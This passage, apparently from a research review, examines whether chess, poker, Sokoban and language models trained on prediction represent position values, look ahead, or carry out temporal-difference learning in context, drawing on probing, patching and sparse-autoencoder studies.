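All of these models except GPT-3.5 also learned to predict the game's result through a separate output, usually called a value head. Training the value head changes the layers it shares with move prediction, so a value estimate found in those layers could have come from learning to predict either moves or results.

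GPT-3.5, a general language model with no value head, predicted human moves better than Maia or Maia-2, so this level of accuracy doesn't require a trained value head. The value heads may still have helped the other two models, since GPT-3.5's advantage could come from being thousands of times larger or from receiving the earlier moves as input, which they did not.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that would be very relevant if not for the problem with value heads. In *Maia-2*, they fitted linear probes for Stockfish's evaluation of middle-game positions. Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as inputs and combines them with the position partway through the network. After that point, the evaluation was easier to decode when the rating input was higher, but whether a player had two bishops was about equally easy to decode at every rating.

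The evaluation was also harder to decode after the network took the rating into account. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network may be adjusting for human error. That would fit the argument that predicting human moves requires the values players perceive, not the correct ones. But a third of Maia-2's training objective was predicting results, so we can't tell from the experiment whether move prediction alone would have produced the evaluation. Tang and colleagues also compare rating levels with one another, not with a probe that only counts pieces.

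In a later study of Maia-3, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) examined how the rating input affects the computation itself. Litman ablated each of the network's 128 attention heads, which move information between squares, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. Averaging the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes, gives a typical depth for the computation. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, this depth increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network when the rating input rose from 700 to 2500.

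As the rating rose, the computation for blunders also moved deeper, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, even though blunders became less likely. The shift was no larger for checkmates that take more moves to complete. The skill input therefore reorganizes how the network scores moves in general. Litman varied only skill, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network represents who is winning.

### Probes for who is winning

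None of these studies fits a probe for position evaluation to a chess network trained on moves alone. The closest is a plot in *Transcendence*. Zhang and colleagues used t-SNE to map last-layer activations from many positions onto two dimensions, where similar activations tend to lie close together. They colored each point by Stockfish's estimate of White's chance of winning. Positions in which the game was already decided formed clusters separate from openings.

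This suggests that the activations are related to the evaluation, but it is weak evidence that the model estimates value. A decided position usually has fewer pieces, comes later in the game and has one side far ahead in material. Any of these differences could produce the clusters. The picture also doesn't show accuracy on new positions or a comparison with an untrained network.

The networks in *Transcendence* also had to predict the result at the end of each game record. The result is obvious after a checkmate, but many games end when a player resigns, and the record then goes straight from an ordinary move to "1-0" or "0-1". Predicting those characters requires judging who was losing, so the result tokens directly train the networks to evaluate positions, as described earlier.

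A poker study comes closer to a proper value probe. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 network on more than two million simulated hands. The simulated players based their decisions partly on equity, an estimate of a hand's chance of winning, so equity should help predict their actions. A nonlinear probe's equity estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, which corresponds to about 35 percent of the variance.

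The probe's accuracy peaked in the early layers and then declined. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers may keep only what is needed to predict the next token. We would also expect this pattern if the probe were computing equity itself from the player's cards, which the input included. A nonlinear probe can do some of that computation, and the main results include no untrained network for comparison. The training also differed from ordinary next-token prediction. Kamel and colleagues moved some tokens from each hand to the end and trained the network to predict only those tokens, so its input sometimes included what happened after the action it was predicting.

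### Why material count is the main control

In chess, "material" means the total worth of a player's pieces, usually with a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The player with more material is usually winning. Let x be 1 if a particular piece stands on a particular square and 0 otherwise, and let c be the worth of that piece, with a minus sign for the opponent's pieces. The material balance is then

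m = Σ c · x

summed over every kind of piece and every square. If a linear probe can estimate each x from the activations h, as x̂ = w·h + b, then

m̂ = (Σ c w)·h + Σ c b

which is another linear probe. So a network that represents the board linearly also makes the material balance linearly decodable, whether or not it computes that balance anywhere. The same is true of any evaluation that adds up a score for each piece on each square, including one that rewards knights for standing near the center.

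In *ChessGPT*, Gillin (2026) trained a transformer on only the moves of about 40,000 human chess games and fitted linear probes for the material balance. The probes had a low average error, and their accuracy varied across layers much as it did for probes of piece positions. We would expect this if both sets of probes were reading the same representation of the board.

His network also shows how such a representation can fail. In one opening, White's king had moved to an unusual square, but the probe still placed it on its starting square. In some other positions, the probes missed some pieces, misplaced others and labeled several as pawns, even putting white pawns on the first and last rows, where pawns can never stand. Probes for tactics such as forks and pins were only modestly better than chance. A value probe would inherit such errors, so a poor result might reflect a faulty board rather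 than a missing evaluation. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess networks with move sequences chosen to expose such faults. In some of its training runs, the board probe and the network learn together. Like a value head, a probe trained this way can create the representation it is meant to detect.

### How to run the missing test

The test would take few resources, because Karvonen has released his networks, code and data, and his board probes needed only 10,000 games. Training a new network would be better, because the researchers could remove every game result from its training data. They should also cut each game off at a random point before the end, because otherwise the place where a record stops would show that somebody had resigned or been checkmated.

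The probe also needs a suitable target. Stockfish's evaluation estimates the outcome between very strong players, while the average result of human games from similar positions estimates the outcome between the players in the training data. These estimates can differ a lot. The formula *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* uses to convert Stockfish's scores gives a player who is one pawn ahead a 59 percent chance of winning, while the expected score mentioned earlier for players rated about 2000 was roughly 70 percent. If the network represents human prospects, a probe trained on Stockfish's evaluations could understate how well the network represents them.

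The researchers would then compare several predictions of the same target on new games:

- a formula that uses only the material balance and the move number
- a linear formula that uses the full board, with one input for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares
- a linear probe on an untrained network
- a linear probe on an identical network trained on random legal games
- a linear probe on the network trained on human games

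The network trained on random games is the most informative control, since it has to learn the board and the rules, but evaluating positions doesn't help it predict moves. Suppose that material explains 50 percent of the variance in the target, the random-games network 60 percent and the human-games network 72 percent. Only the 12-point difference between the networks would be evidence that purposeful play had taught the human-games network something about value. That comparison requires both networks to track the board equally well on the test positions, and a network trained only on the strange positions that random games produce might lose track of an ordinary game.

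Matched positions would provide a stricter test, as they did for the robots. Researchers could pair positions that have the same pieces, side to move and move number, but very different evaluations. They should leave out positions where a valuable piece can be captured at once, because a network that has learned only that people take undefended queens could identify the better position in those pairs. In the remaining pairs, the difference would come from things like an exposed king or a pawn close to promotion.

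Testing whether the network uses the value is harder, because removing results and resignations also removes the outputs that depend most clearly on the level of V. One solution is to train a second network on the same games with resignations left in, and run the earlier steering test on it. Another is to delete a queen from the board representation in an early layer, as Karvonen did with other pieces, and read the value probe several layers later. If the decoded value falls much more when the queen was about to deliver checkmate than when it was trapped in a corner, the later layers are computing more than a piece count.

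## Look-ahead in the Leela chess network

A network that predicts good moves might also represent the moves that follow them. Researchers call it look-ahead when the network's internal computation about those later moves influences its present choice. Some of the best evidence for look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine built around a neural network. Leela is a borderline case for a study of prediction because its network learns to imitate a program that searches through possible moves using a value function.

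### How Leela learns

Leela's network has a policy output, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value output, which predicts whether the game will end in a win, a draw or a loss. The engine uses both to run Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and evaluates the positions they reach. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe it, each pass of the search starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest

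Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier visits, and Q is the average value of the positions reached through the move, measured as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The factor c controls how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. A quiet move with P = 0.9 and Q = 0.1 has received 90 of them, and a sacrifice with P = 0.05 and Q = 0.6 has received 10. The quiet move now scores 0.30 and the sacrifice 0.69, so the next visit goes to the sacrifice. Search can therefore correct the network when the network gives a good move too little probability.

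Leela generates its training games by playing against itself with this search. Training then adjusts the value output to match the result of each game, and the policy output to match the share of visits that each move received:

L = − Σ_a [N(s,a) / Σ_b N(s,b)] log π(a | s)

This is the next-token loss, except that the target is a distribution over moves instead of the single move played. The network therefore also learns how the search divided its visits among the alternatives.

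Each update is therefore supervised, and the policy loss contains no reward. The RL part is the loop that produces the data. The network learns to copy the search, which usually plays better than the network alone, and the improved network guides the next round of search. According to Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the network that researchers have studied most learned from an earlier model's search results rather than from searches it guided itself. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained later networks in a similar way, on a fixed collection of self-play games, and saw no loss of quality in early experiments.

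Leela can thus show what a network learns by copying a searcher, but not what it would learn from human text alone. Human game records usually give one move per position, while Leela's training targets summarize hundreds of evaluations. As with Maia-2, a value estimate in the shared layers could also come from training the value output. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found such a value feature in a newer Leela network, described in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. When the feature was active, the predicted value was above 0.8 about 90 percent of the time.

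### Evidence that Leela represents a follow-up move

Jenner and colleagues studied the policy output without search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and a move's probability depends on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. They guessed that the middle layers might also store information about future moves in the activations for the squares involved.

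In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6 (the "first square"), Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4 (the "follow-up square"). If the network looks ahead, information at h4 should affect the probability it gives to the knight move.

To find positions where look-ahead was likely to matter, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's correct moves more than 10 percent probability. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela gave each correct move at least 50 percent and the smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results therefore describe difficult positions that Leela solves, not its play in general.

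Their first test was activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that greatly lowered Leela's rating of the correct move but barely changed the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the correct move fell, the original activations at that square had contained information that Leela used to choose the move.

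Unsurprisingly, the altered square mattered most in the early layers and the first square mattered most in the last layers. But in the middle layers, the follow-up square became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

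This result alone could have a simpler explanation. The square where a checkmate will happen is often already a weak point in the opponent's defenses, and a network could use that fact without representing any future move. The next experiments make this explanation less likely because they trace how information moves between particular squares.

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the follow-up square back to the first square. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight for this pair lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

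Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues tested whether these heads help work out what a piece could do after the follow-up move. If a rook was going to land on h4, for example, they blocked the information that the rook heads carried out of h4, except to the square where the rook started. Blocking the matching heads lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or using a random square in place of the landing square, had little effect.

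Finally, they trained a probe to find the follow-up square. Given the first square f, the probe scores every square y by combining the activations h at the two squares:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_f) + c

where U and V are learned matrices and c is a learned constant. The probe picked the right square 92 percent of the time using activations after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network. This baseline doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on working out the line, since any trained chess network has useful information about attacks and weak squares. A probe on a trained network that fails these puzzles would be a better control.

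The experiments give good evidence of look-ahead, because the follow-up move can be decoded and interventions on its square change the network's choice of current move. But the mechanism seems specialized. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first move went to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single attention weight mattered less than the rest of the head.

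### Longer lines

Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's third and fourth moves, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the network's choice of current move in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, though still higher than on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

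The results depended heavily on the pattern of moves. The fifth move's square had a strong effect when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square and the fifth landed elsewhere, as when a second sacrifice precedes the decisive move. The effect almost disappeared when the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved. The head in layer 12 responded to the same patterns whether they came early or late in the line, and it mattered most when the line ended in checkmate. Another head was more active in longer lines without a checkmate.

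We would expect a general method of looking ahead to reuse one mechanism at several depths. But a network could also have learned that certain arrangements of pieces go together, and apply this knowledge wherever those arrangements appear. Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Correct moves that later layers override

Look-ahead can affect the output without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues read provisional move probabilities from each layer of the same network by switching off the contributions of all later layers. They found puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not, and called them "forgotten puzzles".

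On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6 percent. The reported figures imply that about 450 of its failures, or two in five, were forgotten puzzles. A larger collection, filtered for difficulty much as in the earlier study, contained 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The pattern also appeared in other Leela networks.

A middle layer could rank the right move first by luck or by a simple rule, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. They counted look-ahead as present if this effect was larger than 95 percent of the effects of patching random squares. Of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, 86 percent met this standard. A probe found the follow-up square up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in solved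 puzzles, although the researchers had to give it the correct first square.

They tested whether the correct move depended on look-ahead in 2,068 of these puzzles where the next-to-last layer still ranked that move first. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 removed the correct move from first place in 30 percent of the puzzles, compared with 10 percent when they cut all 4,095 of the head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44 percent. So the next-to-last layer's answer depended on look-ahead in a substantial share of the puzzles. In the rest, look-ahead information may have passed through other parts of the network, or the network may have found the move by simpler means.

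The later layers seem to bias the network toward safe play. About 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations at layer 13 so that the network would put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 72 percent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the steering strength. On the general set, the network with the same steering solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

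This is evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But with steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. So part of the effect may come from making the network more aggressive in general, which helps because so many puzzles have aggressive solutions. Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network, which gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 29 percent. Switching off a feature that detected one of White's own pawns raised this to 91 percent.

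The training objective doesn't explain these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93 percent of its visits on the correct move. If these positions had appeared in training, the loss would have pushed the network towards the correct move. The table compares the search with the network's own outputs.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
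|---|---|---|
| Correct move's average share of search visits | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Median probability of correct move, next-to-last layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of correct move, final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Average predicted chance of winning, before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Average predicted chance of winning, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The final layer helps in the solved puzzles and hurts in the forgotten ones, as we would expect if its preference for cautious moves is usually right. That preference may come from ordinary games, where it works well, and fail in unusual positions.

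The last two rows also show that the value output agrees with the network's own flawed policy instead of the stronger player whose results it learned from. In the forgotten puzzles, the value output directly predicts a 21.6 percent chance of winning. Averaging its predictions for the positions after each move, weighted by the network's own move probabilities, gives a similar 23.0 percent. But the training games came from a player that used search. Such a player would usually find the winning move, so its chance of winning should be roughly 70 percent (93 percent of 76 percent). The value output likely agrees with the policy because both outputs depend on the same layers and miss the same moves.

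### A stored line or a search

A network could come to represent a winning line in two ways. It might recognize a pattern and recall the moves that usually go with it, as an experienced player recognizes a standard mating attack. Or it might search by generating several options, working out where each leads, and comparing the results. Only search would fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer. Training a network to copy the results of search could produce either method, since the loss depends only on the final probabilities.

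The search that surrounds Leela's network clearly generates and compares options. It found the correct move in 54 percent of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of eight positions, and in 99 percent with a budget of 2,048. The network alone solves none of them, by definition. Yet in 97 percent of these puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's move. If the policy output had reliably compared those values, the network would have avoided nearly all of these mistakes. It might still make such comparisons in other positions, since these puzzles were selected because the network failed them.

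Jenner and colleagues tested only one line per puzzle and did not claim that the network searches. Cruz looked for alternative lines in 609 puzzles where Leela gave about half its probability to each of two first moves. Disrupting the first square of one line made the other line's first move more likely, but softmax alone would cause that in any policy network. Disrupting one line's follow-up square often had the same effect, which suggests that the network represents the continuations of both moves and that each continuation affects the score of its own first move.

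Lin and colleagues found more evidence that Leela processes possible moves separately. For the two most likely moves in a position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced each move's probability. On average, only 7 percent of all the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. The policy output encourages some of this separation because it scores each move from the activations at that move's own squares.

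So the network probably handles several lines in parallel and compares their scores at the output. Researchers haven't found an estimate of how well each line ends that takes the same form across moves and that the network uses to choose between them. Without such an estimate, the evidence is equally consistent with a search and with a set of learned patterns that each raise the probability of a particular move. Researchers could look for one by changing the decoded outcome of one line, leaving its moves intact, and checking whether the network switches to the other line.

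Researchers have explained look-ahead more completely in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined a recurrent network trained by RL. Some of its activations mark the direction in which it will later push a box from each square. Its weights extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the squares where the boxes must go, which requires information about how each move changes the position. When a path meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last steps, so an alternative can replace them. The strength of the activations works like a value function because it determines which path survives. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues changed a Sokoban network's behavior by editing the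 plan in its activations. These networks learned from rewards, so they show that training can produce such a mechanism, but not that prediction alone would.

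## Reward learning inside a language model's prompt

Unlike the Sokoban networks, a next-token predictor receives no rewards, but the text it reads can mention them. Some texts record a person or program trying actions, seeing which ones are rewarded, and adjusting. To predict what such a learner will do next, a network has to infer what the learner has learned so far. It might do this by making something like value updates in its activations as it reads, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers use the term in-context reinforcement learning for cases where a network's choices improve as rewards accumulate in its input.

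### Predicting a learner

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses one of two levers to pull. Its estimated payoff for each lever starts at 0, and after each pull it moves that lever's estimate halfway towards the payoff it received. It chooses between levers as the noisy-rational demonstrator did, with β = 2, but Q is now the learner's own current estimate. In this record it pulls the left lever three times.

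| Pull | Payoff | Error | New estimate for left | Chance that the next pull is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 | 82% |
| 3 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 | 68% |

If the third pull had also paid 1, the last figure would be 85 percent. Both records contain the same actions, so a predictor has to use the payoffs to tell them apart.

A network could also compute the learner's final estimate without computing the errors or updating the estimate as the learner did. The final estimate equals a weighted sum of the payoffs, ⅛ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.375, and an attention layer can produce a weighted sum of earlier inputs in one step.

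### Training on learning histories

Laskin, Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They ran ordinary RL algorithms on many tasks, saved the history of each run from its first attempts to competent play, and trained a transformer to predict the actions. The loss is the usual imitation loss, but the input includes the rewards received so far. The input has to span several episodes to show the learner improving.

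In one environment, the agent is given its position on a 9-by-9 grid but can find the goal only by receiving a reward there. The trained network learned new goals by trial and error with its weights fixed, and it needed less experience than the algorithms it had copied. In another test, with ten levers, the odd-numbered levers usually gave higher rewards during training, and the even-numbered ones usually did afterwards. The network adapted to this reversal better than one trained with RL to adapt quickly. A network trained only on expert play did poorly both before and after the reversal, so the records of improvement seem to matter.

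Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that a network can learn to learn without copying a learner. They gave a transformer a set of recorded interactions with a task, plus a current state, and trained it to predict the best action. (*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this "decision pretraining" as a special case of a general theory, in which one algorithm collects the records and an expert supplies the actions to copy.)

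Suppose one of two levers pays 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The left-hand lever pays on the first pull. It now has an 80 percent chance of being the better lever, so a perfect predictor of the best action assigns probability 0.8 to "left". A network that acts by sampling from its predictions therefore tries the right-hand lever one time in five, and so explores without having trained on exploration. Statisticians call this method posterior sampling, and Lee and colleagues prove that their network does it under certain conditions. In tests with five levers and noisy payoffs, the network chose from recorded data about as well as a hand-designed version of the method.

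The 0.8 in this example is the probability that the left lever is better. The left lever's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which the network never has to compute. Learning well from rewards therefore doesn't show that a network estimates value.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) looked inside a small transformer they had trained by decision pretraining to find rewards in mazes. On a 5-by-5 grid, the network nearly always did as well as possible after seeing a single reward, and it beat Q-learning agents trained on the same records. (Q-learning is a TD method that learns action values, assuming the agent will take the best action at each later step.) A linear probe could read the value of each state accurately, but it could read a value based on straight-line distance to the goal even more accurately. Other tests suggest that the network places the states on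 an internal map, computes the angle to the goal and moves in that direction.

In branching mazes, value was decodable only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the whole journey. Only 6 of the 127 states in these mazes require a move deeper into the maze, and the network seems to mark the recorded transitions on the route to the reward and otherwise head back towards the entrance. It didn't need to look up the steps between its position and the goal when it chose a move, so it wasn't planning a path at that point either. These tasks had shortcuts, and the training actions were always the best ones. A network that predicts a learner who still makes mistakes would benefit more from tracking the learner's current beliefs.

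### TD learning in a single pass

A transformer can also carry out TD learning itself. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved this by writing down weights that do it. The input lists n transitions, each with features φᵢ of a state, features of the next state, and a reward. It ends with the state s whose value the network should estimate. In the simplest case, each layer makes the update

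V(s) ← V(s) + (η/n) Σᵢ δᵢ (φᵢ · φ(s))

where δᵢ is the current TD error of transition i and η sets the step size. Each transition contributes its error in proportion to how similar its state is to s, which is the kind of weighted sum that attention computes. (The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax.)

Suppose the input shows that state A led to state B with no reward, and that B led to the end with a reward of 1. If the steps are large enough to correct each error fully, the first layer raises the value of B from 0 to 1. The transition from A to B now has an error of 1, so the second layer raises the value of A. Each layer extends the reward's effect back one step, whereas an ordinary TD learner would need repeated experience to do this.

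Wang and colleagues also trained such networks on randomly generated tasks. Training asked only for accurate values, but the weights consistently settled on ones that perform TD learning. The theory behind this result is partial, since it covers a single layer and doesn't prove that training must end there. The training also used a TD loss on values, so the result shows what a transformer can do but not what predicting text leads it to do. (Researchers have described a related process, gradient descent carried out in a network's activations, as mesa-optimization.)

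### Llama in a two-step game

Language models can improve their responses using scores in the prompt, without special training. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports a creative-writing test in which the prompt contained Qwen3-32B's earlier responses, each with a reward of 1 or 10. Many attention heads attended more to the high-reward responses, and others to the low-reward ones. So the rewards affect the model's attention, but this doesn't show that the model estimates value.

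In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked directly for values and TD errors in Llama 3 70B. The first task was a text game with two choices per episode. Choosing left or right led to an apple or an orange but earned no reward. A second choice of left or right earned points and ended the episode. The prompt kept a record of every episode. To learn that the first choice mattered, Llama had to connect it to points earned a step later. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, and the choices in the first seven episodes of each run were random so that it saw a variety of outcomes.

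The 70-billion-parameter model often found the best pair of choices, while an 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Demircan and colleagues fitted three simple models to the larger model's choices and compared their negative log-likelihoods, where lower means a better fit. A Q-learning model fit best, at 2,729. A version that learned only from immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a model that repeated earlier actions scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

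The gap of 135 between the first two models is small when averaged over Llama's choices. Their predictions differ only for the first choice of each episode, because the second choice leads straight to the reward. The short-sighted model learns nothing about the first choice, which always earns 0, so it gives each option a probability of 50 percent. Llama made 2,300 first choices itself, so the gap averages about 0.06 per first choice. If the models otherwise agree, Q-learning gave Llama's actual first choice a typical probability of only about 53 percent. This advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, since Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the paper, report a paired test across runs with p = 0.001. But Llama often found the best route, so it may well have learned about the first choice in a way that doesn't much resemble this Q-learning model.

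### A feature that resembles TD error

Demircan and colleagues examined Llama's activations with sparse autoencoders, small networks that express an activation vector as a sum of features, most of which are zero. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks, using 18,000 activation vectors recorded just before Llama's choices. Some of these vectors came from versions of the game in which the rewards or the effects of the first choice changed halfway through, which produces large TD errors.

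Several features correlated with the Q-learning model's values. A feature in block 34 best matched the model's TD error, with a correlation of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variance. In the runs the paper plots, this feature jumped when the rules changed, much as the TD error did.

The correlation is probably somewhat inflated. It is the highest among a few dozen active features in each of 80 blocks. Demircan and colleagues also averaged the TD error over the last four transitions, a window they chose partly because it matched Llama's behavior and activations well. With this much data, luck alone is unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.58, but a feature that tracks recent surprise, or how good the last few rewards were, might.

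The removal tests are stronger evidence. Setting the block-34 feature to zero before each choice made Llama earn significantly fewer points and behave less like the Q-learning model. As a control, the researchers zeroed the feature in the same block that correlated least with TD error, and this didn't worsen the Q-learning model's fit to Llama's choices. Both tests passed Llama's activations through the autoencoder, so reconstruction errors can't explain the difference. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 also weakened later features' correlations with values and TD errors.

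So Llama uses this feature in the game, but it is less clear whether it uses the feature as a TD error. The control feature may have had little to do with the task, and a stricter control would remove one that was equally active but unrelated to the errors. Anything that disrupts learning will also make Llama behave less like a Q-learner. A TD error specifically raises or lowers the estimate for the choice just made. Researchers could test for this by increasing the feature's activation after a single choice and checking whether Llama then makes that choice more often in the same situation, but not in others.

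### Predicting another agent's moves

In the second task, Llama predicted the actions of Q-learning agents. Demircan and colleagues trained 50 of these agents to cross a 5-by-5 grid, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step, and gave Llama the transcripts. This resembles algorithm distillation, except that nobody had trained Llama on such histories for this purpose.

Llama predicted the moves better as the transcript grew longer. To test whether it was only spotting repeated routes, the researchers kept the moves but replaced the rewards with random ones, which made its predictions worse. False rewards could mislead a model that would predict well without any, so the researchers also tried deleting the rewards. Llama's early predictions stayed about as accurate, but its later ones got worse.

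Features in most blocks correlated more strongly with the agent's values than with short-sighted values or values learned from the random rewards. The researchers then removed four features, all from block 40 onwards, whose correlations with the agent's TD error were at least 0.75. This clearly reduced the accuracy of Llama's predictions, while removing weakly correlated features from the same blocks barely changed it. If these features do represent values, they represent those of the agent in the transcript, whereas any values represented in the two-step game would have concerned Llama's own choices.

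The conference version tests the simpler explanation that Llama looks up the most successful episode so far and copies what the agent did in each state. On the original grid, this rule made nearly the same predictions as Llama. On a 7-by-7 grid with random starting points, the rule's predictions stayed near chance, but Llama still learned to predict the agent's actions. Llama's features also correlated more with Q-values than with the rule's values, especially on the larger grid.

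That rules out copying the best episode, but not an internal map like the one Fang and Rajan found. The transcript states the agent's coordinates at every step, so Llama could work out where the goal is and expect the agent to approach it. Because every step carries a penalty, the value of a state for a trained agent falls almost linearly with its distance in steps from the goal, so a feature for distance would look like a feature for value. The TD errors have a similar weakness, because in this task they were averaged over the whole history, and such an average tends to drift towards zero as the agent learns. A feature that tracked the length of the transcript, or how predictable the agent had become, could correlate strongly with that average. The reported controls do not include position in the prompt.

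### Expected future states without rewards

The third task had no rewards. Demircan and colleagues took 15 words, linked them into three groups with a few connections between groups, and generated a random walk from word to neighboring word. Llama predicted each word in the walk from the words before it. Every word had four neighbors, so the best possible accuracy was 25 percent, and Llama reached 24.3 percent.

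TD learning applies here because it can predict things other than reward. The successor representation, M(s, s′), is the expected number of future visits to state s′ starting from s, with later visits discounted. On a path from A to B to C with γ = 0.9, the row for A is 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Its TD error is

δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

where s′ is now the next state and 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for the current state and 0 for all others. This is the ordinary TD error, with visits to states in place of reward. Once a network has M, it can get the value of a state for any reward by multiplying and adding: V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′). If C pays 1 in the example, A is worth 0.81, and if the reward moves to B, A is worth 0.9.

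Llama's features matched the successor representation (a highest correlation of 0.62) better than they matched a table of next-word probabilities (0.49). The gap was larger for the corresponding error signals (0.60 for TD error and 0.18 for next-word surprise). A probe could also identify the words that connect one group to another, although predicting the next word doesn't require this information. Removing the feature in block 64 that best matched the TD error reduced accuracy to 18.9 percent. Random guessing would score 6.7 percent, so most of the ability remained. Demircan and colleagues don't describe a control removal for this task.

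If TD-like features appear without any reward, they are better evidence of a general method for predicting what comes later than of a pursuit of reward. Such a method could help with ordinary text, where the next few sentences depend on where a story or argument is heading. But we don't know whether the same mechanism is used in all three tasks, because each task had its own autoencoders and the features came from different transformer blocks.

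A model could also resemble the successor representation without predicting the future, by keeping a fading memory of the words it recently read. The walk could cross every link in either direction, and every word had the same number of neighbors, so the words that tend to come before a given word also tend to come after it, in the same proportions. On average, the memory would therefore match the successor representation exactly. A graph with one-way links would distinguish memory from prediction, because the words before and after a given word would tend to differ.

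Researchers have had a similar argument about a related task. *ICLR* (2025), short for "in-context learning of representations", also had a language model read random walks on a graph of unrelated words, and found that the model's activations for the words took on the shape of the graph. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reports Arditi's reply that induction heads can explain the result. These attention heads find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever followed them, so they don't need to represent the whole graph.

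Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks from a grid and a ring, and found both shapes in separate parts of the activations. They then patched the activations at the last word of a grid walk into a run on a ring walk that ended with the same word. Patching late layers raised the model's predictions for grid neighbors, including those whose links the ring walk had never shown. Patching earlier layers didn't affect the unseen links, and steering with a single direction for "grid" had a smaller effect on them. They conclude that induction and a representation of the graph operate together. Their experiment doesn't test whether the model learns the graph by TD updates.

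### Replications and the choice of checkpoint

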